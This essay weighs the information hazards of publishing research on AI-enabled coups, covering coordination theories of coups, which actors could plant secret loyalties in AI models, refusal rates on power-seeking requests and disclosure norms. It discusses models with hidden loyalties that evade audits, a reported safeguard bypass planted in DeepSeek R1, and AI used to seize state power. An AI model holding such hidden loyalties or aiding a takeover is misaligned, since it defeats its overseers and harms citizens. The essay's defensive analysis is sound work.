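Bostrom calls part of this a recognition hazard, meaning a threat to a social fiction that depends on "shared knowledge not becoming common knowledge or not being publicly acknowledged". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. His example is two gentlemen in a small room, one of whom has broken wind. Both know, and each may know that the other knows, but they can avoid embarrassment as long as neither has to admit it.

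A cabinet could be in a similar position. Suppose every minister privately suspects that the president's new drones would obey even his illegal orders. The ministers can keep working together while nobody mentions it. Once a newspaper reports the suspicion, each minister has to decide how to respond, taking into account that the others are deciding too.

This can raise *p* even if nobody learns anything about anyone's ambitions. Say an executive thinks there is a 0.3 chance that his rival wants power for its own sake. While he believes that only he has read the warning, his *p* is 0.3. After it becomes public, he must also consider that a rival without such ambition might be afraid of him. If he thinks there is a 0.3 chance that such a rival would grab power out of fear, his *p* becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.51, which is past the threshold.

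A scramble fits Bostrom's broader category of norm hazard better, because a recognition hazard requires people to know the awkward fact already and a scramble doesn't. A norm hazard is information that disrupts the expectations on which a social norm depends. In his example of corruption, honest people prosper where most others are honest and get cheated where most others are not, so information that changes what people expect can tip a society from one state into the other. Restraint among powerful people could break down in the same way. A forecast of a scramble is still an awkward fit, because Bostrom considers only true information, and the forecast could be false when published and come true because people believed it.

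### How so few soldiers can win

Expectations also affect whether a coup succeeds once it has started. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game. In such a game, according to the definition reproduced in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, each person has an incentive to do what the others are doing, and so bases his choice on what he believes they will do. Singh rejects the view, which he associates with Luttwak, that a coup is a kind of battle, and also the view that it is a kind of election in which the more popular side wins. He draws on coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000 and on hundreds of hours of interviews about coups in Ghana.

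In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh said that some officers had backed the side they thought was starting to win, even though they preferred the other, to spare the country a bloody conflict. He also thinks this helps explain why countries that have had coups tend to have more of them, since officers expect their colleagues to go along with a coup if the last one succeeded.

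In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the podcast host Daniel Filan (2025) asked how a third of an army could beat the other two thirds. Davidson, drawing on Singh, answered that it couldn't if the larger group knew its members were all on the same side. But if they are unsure of one another, he said, even a tenth of the army might win, because each of the other soldiers sees no one else resisting and decides not to be the first.

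Ghana's coup of 1981 is an extreme case. According to 80,000 Hours, ten soldiers carried it out. *Power Lies Trembling*, an essay on Singh's book, attributes the success of their leader, Jerry Rawlings, largely to the government's broadcasts, which warned people about him and begged them not to cooperate. Soldiers who heard this could reasonably conclude that the government was frightened. But Rawlings also had unusual advantages. He had already ruled Ghana for a few months in 1979, and the country had been through so many coups that another success was easy to imagine.

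The broadcasts are the closest example in this literature of a warning that helped the person it warned about. They came from a government in trouble and named a particular man, so soldiers could learn much more from them about who was likely to win than from a research report that describes a general danger. But a claim that AI-enabled coups are practically unstoppable could still do harm by giving soldiers or company employees who believed it less reason to resist.

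Robots that obeyed one leader would not need to guess what other robots would do, so human expectations would matter less to the outcome of a coup. Until armies are fully automated, expectations could matter even more than usual, because a partly automated army still contains people who might stand aside. Davidson suggested that a plotter might succeed with a tenth of an army's AI systems if the others did nothing in a constitutional crisis. AI systems that refuse to join a coup are therefore only a partial safeguard if they also refuse to oppose it.

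### How expectations can defeat a coup

In August 1991, most of the senior members of the Soviet government tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev. They had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who was holding out in the Russian parliament. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, summarises Singh's explanation of why they lost. Partly by spreading misinformation, Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters had little support and that soldiers were deserting them. The plotters became almost certain that their own troops would disobey, and called off the attack on the parliament at the last moment.

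Orbach, a historian, found the same pattern in the German officers' plot of July 1944. On the first afternoon, assurances that the whole army had joined swayed many officers. Then Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, and even some of the plot's supporters began to desert it.

Where soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the law, as in mature democracies, a plotter has to change a great many minds before anyone will follow him. A publication that reminded soldiers how widely their colleagues share this loyalty could strengthen that expectation. An AI company's engineers could strengthen a similar expectation among themselves by publicly promising to refuse to build secret loyalties into AI systems. An engineer is less likely to feel alone in refusing if he knows his colleagues have made the same promise.

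Singh's theory has critics. Seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and Orbach thinks he underrates ideology. When young officers occupied central Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided commanders seemed ready to join them until the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered the revolt put down. His order may have let each officer predict what the others would do, but only because they all believed in his authority. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* cites Ghana's failed coup of 1967 as a similar problem for the theory. The plotters controlled the messages people heard, but mid-level officers loyal to the government still arrested them. In Turkey in 2016, plotters took over a major broadcaster, but President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

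Incentives matter as well as beliefs. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) used data on many countries' security forces and sixteen case studies to examine what happens when rulers balance the army with other armed forces. Balancing made coups less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist and less by making it harder for the forces to coordinate. In the assurance game, this reduces the gain from a grab, and it supports the idea that publicising safeguards should do more than offer reassurance.

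### How much evidence there is for a scramble

Nobody has shown that a publication about AI or anything else set off a scramble for power. The coup contagion studies don't settle the question, because they don't measure what rivals within one country think of each other.

There is better evidence that expectations can restrain people over several decades. Singh told Democracy Paradox that overthrowing a government was widely acceptable through the 1970s, and that a norm against it then developed, backed by suspended aid and diplomatic penalties. Coup leaders used to argue openly that soldiers governed better. Later ones insisted that they hadn't staged a coup and promised a quick return to democracy. He finds this change especially telling because coup leaders made these excuses when they were strongest. Still, because the norm was backed by real penalties, no one can say how much expectations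 alone would have achieved. Singh thought the norm had eroded by 2022, when he wrote *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*.

Local history probably also matters a lot. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, argued that a country where bloodless coups are routine needs a different analysis from one where a coup is a complete break with legitimacy. An American general's *p* for his fellow generals is presumably tiny, and a paper alone would not raise it to near 3/7. The heads of AI companies have no comparable record of mutual restraint, so their expectations may be easier to change. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by asking officials and AI company staff what they expect of their rivals before and after they read a warning.

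### Stories with a hero

A story can affect ambition as well as fear. In Forethought's scenario, Nathan Reeves is afraid that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon, a motive many readers would find sympathetic. He ends the story as head of state, promising a "more rational governance structure". A reader in a similar job could identify with Reeves, and might find it easier to adopt his reasoning than to copy his method.

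Bostrom's template hazard includes bad role models, whom people can imitate without meaning to, and a vivid story adds an evocation hazard. His example of a temptation hazard is a recovering alcoholic who reads a loving description of a fine wine. The 80,000 Hours story about Apex AI carries less of this risk, since its executives have no names and it reveals little of what they think or feel. These risks are plausible but speculative. There seems to be no study of how powerful people react to such stories, and most readers presumably see Reeves as the villain.

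### Leaders who install their own allies

When a summary of Forethought's report appeared on the forum LessWrong, one commenter suggested that a leader who believed the warning might put his own allies in charge of AI companies and move against people he disliked, so that if anyone seized power, it would be someone on his side. The leader might also speed up the AI race with China. The commenter raised this as something to consider and did not really endorse it.

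Another reader replied that this is a poor strategy even for a selfish leader. Only one person or a small group can win such a contest, any given leader is unlikely to win, and allies can turn on him. A selfish leader would do better to join everyone else in making a coup impossible. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union installed and supported dictators of doubtful loyalty throughout the Cold War.

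The objection is serious because appointing allies is often legal and takes much less nerve than a coup. In the assurance game, it would be a third choice with a payoff of 9 if the rival holds back and 3 if she grabs. Its expected payoff is 9 − 6*p*, which makes it the best choice when *p* is between 0.25 and about 0.67. An actor whose *p* rose from 0.2 to 0.3 would still not attempt a coup, but he would start appointing allies. His rival, who can't see his reasons, may take the appointments as the first stage of a grab and raise her own *p*.

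Safeguards can make rivals more afraid of one another if the leader chooses who runs them. A new office to audit AI companies would not reassure the president's opponents if he could fill it with loyalists. If several rival parties had to approve its members, his opponents would have less reason to fear him, and he would have less to gain from fear.

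## Which hazard matters for which actor

Which hazard matters depends on what a reader already has and still needs. The same paper on AI-enabled power grabs could give a junior engineer a procedure he had failed to work out, but contain nothing new for the president of his country. The table gives a rough judgement for five kinds of actor in a country with advanced AI.

| Actor | Has the idea? | Lacks detail? | Could attention change his intentions? | What else stops him? |
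|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of an AI project | Almost certainly | Yes, but mostly detail that nobody has yet | Yes, if he is an opportunist | Fear of exposure, and no army of his own |
| Head of state | Probably | Very little | Yes, mainly where AI is new to the government | Courts, legislators, and officials and soldiers who refuse |
| Military faction | Of a coup, yes; of AI's part in one, perhaps not | On the technical side | Yes, partly through what officers expect of one another | Loyalty to the law, and the danger of sounding out colleagues |
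| Foreign state | Yes | Little about methods, more about its target | Hardly | Fear of being identified, and retaliation |
| Junior insider with technical access | Probably | Often | Perhaps, though he could do little alone | Monitoring, prosecution, and no route to command |

### What each actor has and what he needs

A head of state needs the least help from published research. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Davidson gave Daniel Filan the example of an American president who insists, during a crisis with China, that military AI must obey the commander-in-chief, as every earlier weapon has. Davidson called this strategy "quite obvious", so a president could think of it unaided. The president wouldn't need secrecy either, because he could claim at every step to be entitled to what he was asking for. Davidson thought such an army clearly went against the intention of the American Constitution,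 but he couldn't be confident that the text forbids one, since it was written without robots in mind. Published detail might help a president with the legal argument, but his lawyers could already make it, and his main obstacle is the people who can see where his orders lead.

Davidson was most pessimistic about fairly autocratic countries, such as China and Russia, where the ruler has already done at least half the work of a power grab. Such a ruler needs nothing from a warning about this risk, but the officials around him could still find it useful because they have some power left to lose.

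The head of an AI company has the strongest systems by default, whereas a president would have to fight for them. But the company head has no lawful claim on an army's obedience, so the systems' loyalty to him would have to be secret. Davidson suggested that the risk of exposure might deter him until quite late, because someone could invent a better test five years afterwards and run it on a stored copy of the model. A secretly loyal general-purpose model also wouldn't control any tanks itself. It would have to build the same loyalty into hundreds of specialised military systems while contractors reviewed the designs and the army looked for foreign spies. Davidson thought this might be impossible.

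Filan suggested that a company head who creates an AI system that can hide its loyalties may also be deterred by the worry that it is hiding something from him. Davidson was less reassured, because the company could keep its best tests for hidden loyalties to itself and use them to check the system. He did agree that a company with this worry would hesitate to push its systems into military use, which a coup would require.

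Military officers already know how coups work, but in the United States they can hardly discuss one. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that merely suggesting one would cause alarm. Automation helps a faction only if the faction controls the machines, and Davidson thought the people who buy military AI and set up its software would be better placed to tamper with it than commanders in the field. An ambitious colonel may never have considered that those people could help him, and a prominent article could give him the idea. It might also give officers an innocent reason to raise the subject with one another.

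Sources disagree about foreign states. *AI Integrity* judges them the most likely to tamper with American AI systems, while Forethought ranks the leaders of AI projects first as a source of secret loyalties. Much of the disagreement arises because *AI Integrity* also counts sabotage, such as a drone that fails to fire on certain targets, and a state can want that without wanting to install a new government. For power grabs, Forethought's ranking seems the better guide. Whether the aim is sabotage or a power grab, an intelligence service has its own specialists and has presumably read whatever researchers publish. But it has little access to the company, and it faces diplomatic consequences and possibly retaliation if investigators trace the attack.

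A junior insider has access but may lack everything else a power grab requires. *AI Integrity* points out that junior engineers work directly on training data and models, and attract less notice than executives. Davidson thought the best-placed staff were those who run post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's personality and goals. But an engineer working alone has only his own skills, and he risks prison. Even if he succeeded in making a model loyal to himself, he would have no army to deploy it in.

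### Do the people who could use detail need it?

One could argue that published detail matters least, because only people who command an army or control frontier AI could carry out a power grab of this kind. Those people have experts on their staff, or AI systems as good as experts, so they could find out for themselves anything a researcher could publish.

The opening claim is roughly right about a whole power grab, but outsiders can carry out parts of one. According to *AI Integrity*, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted a hidden way around the safeguards in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025, without any access to the company. This falls far short of taking over a state, but it shows that the people who can tamper with a model outnumber those who run AI companies.

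The junior insider is a clearer exception, since he has access but may lack the expertise. To use invented numbers, suppose an engineer who tried to plant a secret loyalty would have a 2% chance of succeeding, and a published procedure would raise this to 20%. The same procedure would raise the chance for his company's chief executive only from 50% to 52%, because the executive's AI systems could work out most of it anyway.

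After planting the loyalty, an insider must still use it to take control of a state. If the engineer has a 0.001 chance of doing so and the chief executive has a 0.1 chance, the procedure adds 0.00018 to the engineer's overall chance of success and 0.002 to the chief executive's. The chief executive is still the greater worry, even though he hardly needed the help. It would take about a dozen equally willing engineers to add as much risk as he does, but a large AI company employs far more than that. So the argument that detail adds little depends partly on how many insiders would try.

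An insider could also get expertise from a foreign intelligence service, which would value his access. *AI Integrity* treats recruited employees as a threat in both categories. But a foreign service would want the model to be loyal to it, whereas a published procedure would let the insider make the model loyal to himself.

If a chief executive, like the one in Kastner's story, doesn't dare ask his own engineers about secret loyalties, he is also closer to the insider's position than you would expect from his budget.

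The argument that "they could find out for themselves" also leaves out how long that would take. Suppose a president expects to lose office in ten months. If his staff need a year to work out how to get control of the army's machines, and a published analysis cuts this to nine months, he can try only because of the publication. If he had two years left, his staff would have worked it out in time without it. Time matters less for someone with very advanced AI. Forethought expects that such systems could do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day, so a person who controls them would rarely be short of time to plan, though he might still be short of time to persuade others.

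Finally, some of the detail that would help a company head does not exist yet. No expert can tell him today whether a loyalty planted in a model now would get past the tests used in five years. Davidson wants researchers to find out under what conditions a defender reliably catches a deliberately hidden loyalty, given what the attacker and the defender can each see and change. Companies need those results to secure their training, but a company head could also use them to judge whether his own company's defences fall short. He could not have commissioned the work himself without explaining why he wanted it.

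The argument is therefore strong for heads of state, whose plan is simple, and for foreign states, which have their own specialists. It is weak for insiders, and weaker for company heads than one would expect given their resources.

### What AI advisers change

An AI adviser can give a plotter ideas and detail on request, and can fit both to his own country. A published paper adds nothing if the AI system would have told him the same things, so papers help plotters more when AI systems have better safeguards. For example, a paper might raise a plotter's chance of success by 10 percentage points if he had no other help. If there is an 80% chance that an AI system would tell him as much, the paper adds only 2 points on average. If safeguards cut that chance to 10%, the paper adds 9 points.

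Safeguards on public models were patchy in 2026. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on requests in which a user wanted to take power from somebody else. On average, the models refused 23.6 per cent of these requests. The average was 41.3 per cent when a whole society would lose power and 13.8 per cent when one person would. Across all requests that would shift power, average refusal rates ranged from about 1 per cent for the most compliant model to 35 per cent for the strictest.

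A user refused by one model can ask another. If three models each refused 41.3 per cent of requests independently, only about 7 per cent of requests would be refused by all three. Some requests would probably be refused by any model, so the real figure would be higher, but the help a user could get would still depend more on the most permissive model than on the average one.

This is weaker evidence about coups than it looks. Many of the requests concerned workplaces, markets or fiction. Each was a single message that specified no method, and the researchers switched off the models' reasoning. They also counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained nothing significant that advanced the user's goal, so a reply could count as compliance without giving advice that would work. Frequent refusal also doesn't guarantee much protection. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues,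 2026) studied political refusals in ten models and found that the strictest models were not the hardest to get round.

Safeguards also restrict some people more than others. When Davidson spoke to 80,000 Hours, his understanding was that people inside leading labs could fairly easily get a model that follows any instruction, including illegal ones. Forethought worries that chief executives and heads of state could demand unrestricted access to much stronger systems later. For them, an adviser may already make most publications redundant. Forethought expects companies to restrict employees' access as the models become more dangerous, so junior staff could lose theirs. Published procedures would then matter again to an engineer who can no longer ask an unguarded model.

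People who might resist a power grab could find that their AI advisers won't help them organise, even if the ruler's adviser is unguarded. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse a political request about China than an otherwise identical one about a foreign or fictional country. The models were also more likely to refuse requests to mobilise people than their political slant alone would explain, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government.

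In some ways AI makes published work more useful to a plotter. A general who can't follow a technical paper can ask an AI system to explain it, and a system that would refuse to devise a plan might agree to summarise someone else's. Forethought proposes that AI systems should alert independent parties when anyone asks for help with a coup. If that worked, asking an AI system for advice would be about as risky for a plotter as asking an engineer, and reading a published paper would be safer.

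The kind of detail published also matters. Davidson expected in 2025 that AI would become good at coding and mathematics before strategic planning, because developers can automatically check code but not political plans. If he was right, AI advisers will make published technical procedures redundant sooner than published analysis of how to outmanoeuvre a legislature.

### Opportunists and determined plotters

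Forethought suspects that many actors "might be opportunistic about seizing power" rather than determined plotters. This also affects which information is dangerous. For example, a company head might become the only person able to instruct the strongest AI systems without having planned it, and not notice that this gives him an easy chance to seize power. A prominent article about people in his position might make him notice. More detail would do little for him, because an easy chance leaves no hard problems to solve. A determined plotter would have noticed the possibility long ago, so the article would tell him nothing new. But he has no easy chance, and detail could help him solve some of the problems he faces.

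The next table uses invented numbers in the earlier formula for the chance of harm. The opportunist's chances of considering a route, then trying it, then succeeding are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. The plotter's are 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Attention doubles the opportunist's chance of considering the route, and detail adds 0.05 to each actor's chance of success.

| Chance of harm | Opportunist | Determined plotter |
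|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| After more attention | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| After useful detail | 0.011 | 0.075 |

Attention adds 0.010 to the opportunist's risk and nothing to the plotter's, while detail adds 0.001 to the opportunist's and 0.025 to the plotter's. On these numbers, attention does more total harm than detail once there are three or more opportunists for every plotter. Nobody knows the real ratio. Forethought hopes to prevent most attempts by removing the easy chances, which only makes sense if opportunists would make most of the attempts.

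Liu and colleagues cite work on censorship by Roberts (2018), who showed that making information harder to obtain deters many people, even when determined ones can get round the obstacle. By analogy, withholding detail should work best on opportunists, but only when the detail would otherwise reach them without effort. An opportunist will not search technical appendices for a procedure, so leaving it out of one changes little for him. Printing the procedure in a popular article, however, could turn a difficult plot into an easy opportunity. Withholding detail from a determined plotter only delays him, unless he couldn't rediscover it or get it from an AI system.

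An article that draws an opportunistic company head's attention to his position may also alert his board, which could divide up control of the systems before he has decided anything. A determined plotter would look for a way around this, but an opportunist would probably give up.

The distinction between opportunists and deliberate plotters corresponds to two of Forethought's risk factors, singular loyalty and secret loyalties. Singular loyalty can arise without anyone planning a coup, so an opportunist could exploit it. Anyone who builds a secret loyalty is already acting deliberately. Attention is therefore the greater concern with singular loyalty. Attention might also tempt someone to start building a secret loyalty, but after that they need detailed information.

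People do change from one type to the other. Davidson thinks it quite likely that company heads will use their influence over AI to gain a little more power, but he sees a fair chance that they would be unwilling to plant a secret loyalty.

### Detail, prominence or neither

There is a strong case that detail is the main danger where many people have access but few have expertise. A company could test this when running the exercise that Forethought recommends, in which a team tries to plant a secret loyalty. It could recruit ordinary engineers, give them all the same AI help, and give half of them the published research as well. If the engineers with the research succeeded much more often, detail would be worth guarding closely. If both groups did equally well, the research would be adding nothing to what engineers could already do with AI help.

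The case for treating publicity as a hazard starts from how little most powerful people have thought about AI-enabled power grabs. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Davidson for 80,000 Hours, called the danger "relatively obvious" once somebody points it out, and Davidson replied that it was surprisingly neglected. Publicity makes the most difference when people have overlooked something obvious. The evidence that coups inspire other coups is weak, which counts against this view, but the officers in those coups already knew the method. AI companies could look for direct evidence in their own records. Forethought recommends that they log how people use their systems, along with each user's role and duties. A rise in requests for help with seizing power after heavy press coverage would be much stronger evidence if the requests came from officials and senior staff rather than students and journalists.

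History gives more support to the view that publication hardly matters, because power grabs depend on motive and opportunity. The companies discussed here all had access to the idea of a coup, but their opportunities differed. Arms manufacturers have always known what their weapons can do, yet Davidson told AXRP that he was not aware of any that had used them to stage a coup. He thought this was because soldiers committed to the rule of law operate the weapons, and because several companies supply them. Rich American companies did occasionally help to bring about coups in very poor countries, where they presumably faced fewer obstacles.

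Davidson's estimate fits this view. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, a figure he called "very made up". To explain it, he described a couple of uncertain steps, each with a chance of perhaps 40 per cent. A company's leaders would have to do something really egregious, and it would have to work. He did not list the possibility that the leaders would fail to think of it.

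The view that motive and opportunity, rather than knowledge, limit power grabs seems closest to the truth for heads of state and company heads, the actors Forethought fears most. It fits junior insiders badly, since they may have motive and access but still not know how to proceed. It also assumes that people always recognise an opportunity, which an opportunist may fail to do.

If motive and opportunity determine whether people try to seize power, attempts should follow changes such as a government putting its army's machines under one commander, whatever researchers have recently published. This view would be less plausible if people with similar opportunities behaved differently depending on whether they had read the research. Researchers could learn something useful without waiting for a coup by asking former officials and company staff who don't know the literature how somebody in their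 old job might use AI to seize power. If most of them soon described the routes in Forethought's report, publishing those routes revealed little. If they struggled, the idea is less common than it seems to people who work on it every day. The interviews would spread the idea a little further, which is a good reason to choose people who have retired.

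## What each kind of hazard implies for publication

A paper that gives a plotter an idea may give the same idea to a legislator who could stop him. Whether publication makes everyone safer depends on which of them can do more with the idea. AI researchers have argued about publication before. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news. Two master's students at Brown University then rebuilt the model and published their copy to show that holding it back was futile.

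Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, noticed that people debating whether to publish AI research kept borrowing arguments from computer security. Security researchers usually warn a program's maker about a flaw and publish it soon afterwards, which works because the maker can often fix the flaw within weeks and send the fix to users over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that problems exposed by AI research would be as easy to fix, and proposed a way to compare how much a publication helps attackers and defenders.

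### What attackers and defenders can do with a paper

An attacker gains nothing from a paper if he would have got the knowledge anyway, can't understand it, or lacks the other things he needs to use it. Attackers gain most when they are able to use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone".

Defenders face the same limits and also need a solution that works and that people will adopt. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, and they had a point, because he knew of no complete remedy short of giving up master keys. Nuclear engineering is a harder case still, because a centrifuge blueprint helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build a better shelter.

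Some defenders, such as Facebook, employ so many AI researchers that they would probably discover a threat themselves. For power grabs, the defenders with that much expertise mostly work for companies whose leaders are among those who might attempt one. Legislators, board members and voters know less, so they would benefit more from being told.

People trying to prevent a power grab mainly need the idea, and enough attention to the subject that others will listen. A legislator who knows that an army's machines might obey one person can propose a law against it. A board member can ask who is able to change a model's training, and an employee may recognise a strange request from a superior. None of them needs a tested procedure, but auditors need some detail, because a general warning is very little help in choosing which tests to run.

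Shevlane and Dafoe are pessimistic mainly because AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are harder to repair than software. Criminals have used a cloned voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and nobody wants to stop trusting familiar voices. Military obedience is a similar weakness, since an army that questioned every order would be useless. But safeguards against power grabs have to reach far fewer people than advice about telephone calls does. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and one ministry may buy all the models an army uses. Defenders can also put conditions into contracts before the army depends on these models, which should be much easier than changing the army afterwards.

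The framework leaves out structural risks such as military instability, so it wouldn't cover a scramble among rivals. It also leaves out benefits other than security. An important one here is informing citizens, who have an interest in knowing how someone might take away their say in government, even if they can't do much about it.

### How much defence makes up for publicity

The earlier formula for the chance of harm, *a* × *c* × *s*, can show how good the defences have to be. The first actor in that invented example had a 0.9 chance of considering a route to power, a 0.01 chance of then trying it and a 0.2 chance of succeeding. Publicity that raises his *c* to 0.015 raises the chance of harm from 0.0018 to 0.0027. If the publicity also leads to safeguards, *s* falls, and the two effects cancel out when

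0.9 × 0.015 × *s* = 0.0018

which gives an *s* of about 0.133. If safeguards cut *s* to 0.1, the chance of harm is 0.00135, a quarter less than before anyone published.

A new idea can require much more of defenders. In the same example, publication raised the second actor's *a* from 0.1 to 0.6, so defenders would have to cut his *s* from 0.2 to about 0.033 to offset the increase.

The safeguards may also never arrive. Suppose publicity has a chance *d* of leading to safeguards that cut the first actor's *s* from 0.2 to 0.1. The expected chance of harm is then 0.0027 − 0.00135 × *d*, which is below 0.0018 only if *d* is more than two thirds. Even safeguards that were certain to come could come too late. If the risk were spread evenly over ten years, they would have to arrive within about three years and four months to keep the chance of harm below 0.0018. Most of the risk probably comes later,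 when AI is more capable, so defenders may have longer.

These figures are too pessimistic in one respect, because they cover only a man whom the publicity influences, while safeguards also restrain people who never heard the warning. If publicity raises *c* for three out of ten such actors, the combined risk from all ten rises from 0.018 to 0.0207. Safeguards that apply to all ten need only cut *s* to about 0.174 to cancel the increase. An author should count only safeguards that result from the publicity, but their wider reach is still a strong argument for telling people.

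### Keeping detail from the wrong readers

Authors can redact operational detail or give it only to people who need it. Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings together AI companies and other groups, observes that it is often unclear whom an AI researcher should notify. For example, realistic fake video exploits a feature of human eyesight, so there is no company to notify that could fix the weakness.

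The obvious person to notify about a flaw that could enable a power grab may be the person who would exploit it. If the researcher who discovered the flaw in the drones reports it privately to the defence ministry, the minister could be among the first to learn that the drones would obey his illegal orders. The researcher would do better to tell the ministry, the manufacturer and the legislature's defence committee at the same time.

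A researcher who finds a flaw also has to decide when to publish. Partnership on AI lists options including waiting until a remedy is in place, releasing the work in stages, and announcing a date in advance. Waiting for a remedy is safest if the people responsible want to fix the flaw. If they might prefer to keep it, announcing a date is better because it stops them from delaying publication indefinitely.

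*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that researchers share the secretly loyal models they build for study, under standards of responsible disclosure. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that trained models mostly help people who couldn't afford the training, while code mostly helps the less skilled. A model loyal to an invented company would be useless for taking over a state, but a plotter could learn from it which audits fail, so it makes sense to check who is asking for the model, as Lewis and colleagues suggest for biological information. Checking takes work and invites complaints about gatekeeping.

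Restricting circulation creates a political risk that is mostly absent in biology. Health officials who receive the genetic sequence of a toxin are not the main suspects if somebody misuses it. But if only AI companies and security officials receive research on how to tamper with AI systems, the people best placed to stage a power grab will also be the only ones who understand the defences. The recipients should therefore include people who would lose if another recipient seized power, such as opposition legislators and independent auditors.

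Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They reject the argument that none of this is worthwhile because another group will soon publish the same method. Every group could use that argument to excuse itself.

### Ideas that are not yet public

An author can prevent misuse of a bare idea only by withholding it before it becomes public. The idea of secret loyalties is already public. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, which anyone can read online, even covers the scenario in which a loyalty passes to successor systems. Leaving the idea out of another paper would now protect hardly anyone and would make the paper less useful to defenders.

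Biosecurity offers useful precedents for handling an idea that really is new. Lewis and colleagues advise researchers to consider the hazard before they do the work. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt calls for experts to review certain experiments confidentially at the planning stage. He and his colleagues had earlier consulted experts from several fields before publishing on gene drives, which spread an engineered change through a wild population. The experts agreed that gene drives would be hard to misuse because they spread slowly, are easy to detect and can be overwritten with another gene drive.

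Those three reasons make good tests for a newly discovered route to power. An army's open purchase of machines loyal to the president might pass the first two, since it could take years and people could see it happening. A secret loyalty fails the second test because it is designed to be hidden. Successful entrenchment fails the third by definition.

People may also need to hear about a dangerous idea so that they don't carry it out by accident. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that their modified mousepox virus had unexpectedly killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary virus. Some experts thought this should have stayed secret because it suggested how someone might make smallpox resistant to vaccines. The Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without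 realising the danger. Similarly, an army can end up with machines that obey one person even if nobody intends a coup, and only a public warning will reach all the officials who might buy such machines.

Lewis and colleagues think raising the alarm needs a stronger justification when the worst possible outcome is more severe. They apply a higher standard to mousepox, where the worst case threatens civilisation, than to the botulinum discovery. By that reasoning, raising the alarm about a new route to permanent rule over a major country should require a very strong justification. An author who discovers such a route could first tell a few people who can block it.

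### What silence gives away

Trying to withhold information can itself reveal something. The attempt to ban *Spycatcher* drew attention to the book, but at least the attempt was public. Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing and deduced that the research had become secret. His case is more troubling because nobody had announced that there was anything to hide.

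A review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books confirms the story and dates Flyorov's letter to Stalin to April 1942. The silence alerted Flyorov, but it is much less certain that his letter changed anything. According to Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026), Stalin responded by promptly setting up a bomb programme. But the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* cautions that Stalin may never have seen the letter. Soviet intelligence had also obtained a British report concluding that an atomic bomb was feasible.

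Flyorov already had the idea of a bomb. He had worked on fission for years, and in another letter from 1942 he sketched an experimental bomb for his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov. The secrecy kept the contents of the papers from him, but he inferred from their absence that other countries were taking the idea seriously, which made it more urgent to him. In Bostrom's terms, this was an attention hazard.

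Flyorov could draw his conclusion because papers on a busy subject had suddenly stopped appearing. If an AI company that regularly published on secret loyalties stopped doing so, its rivals' engineers might wonder what it had found. The company could avoid this by leaving construction methods out of every paper from the beginning, including papers on methods that failed, so that no single omission would stand out. Secrecy imposed late also tends to start a public argument. Lewis and colleagues warn that such an argument draws attention to the information and helps bad actors identify which approaches experts consider most dangerous.

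### Wording, audience and repetition

If the hazard is attention, an author can use neutral language, choose who hears about the subject, and avoid repeating it needlessly. Specialists had long known that laboratories could assemble large viruses before a team built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from commercially made DNA. Journalists then explained the implications to a wider audience. Esvelt suggests that the team could have published evidence that horsepox worked as a vaccine without mentioning where the virus came from.

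Researchers studying secret loyalties could do something similar by training a model to favour an invented soft-drink company. They could still test many detection methods on it, and a newspaper would be less likely to turn the result into a story about a coup. But a legislator might not see why the experiment mattered, so someone would have to explain it to her separately. Talking to a legislative committee also draws less attention from ambitious outsiders than a press campaign does, though some committee members may be ambitious too.

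Jargon, which Lewis and colleagues list among the milder forms of obscurity, sometimes gives biologists a little protection. AI advisers that explain technical papers have weakened that protection.

All of these measures can also reduce public support for defenders, since voters won't demand audits they have never heard of. Ranking safeguards instead of routes to power is one way to limit that loss. A legislator mostly needs to know which safeguard to adopt first. A list of the routes most likely to work would help her too, but it would be just as useful to a plotter.

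### Advice for people who work on power grabs

The 80,000 Hours profile gives three pieces of advice for keeping this work from backfiring. People should be thoughtful about the risks, and should probably work on something else if they lack good judgement and have nobody to correct them. They should use less adversarial language, and they should prefer work that power-seekers would find hard to misuse, such as transparency measures and audits, over detailed threat models.

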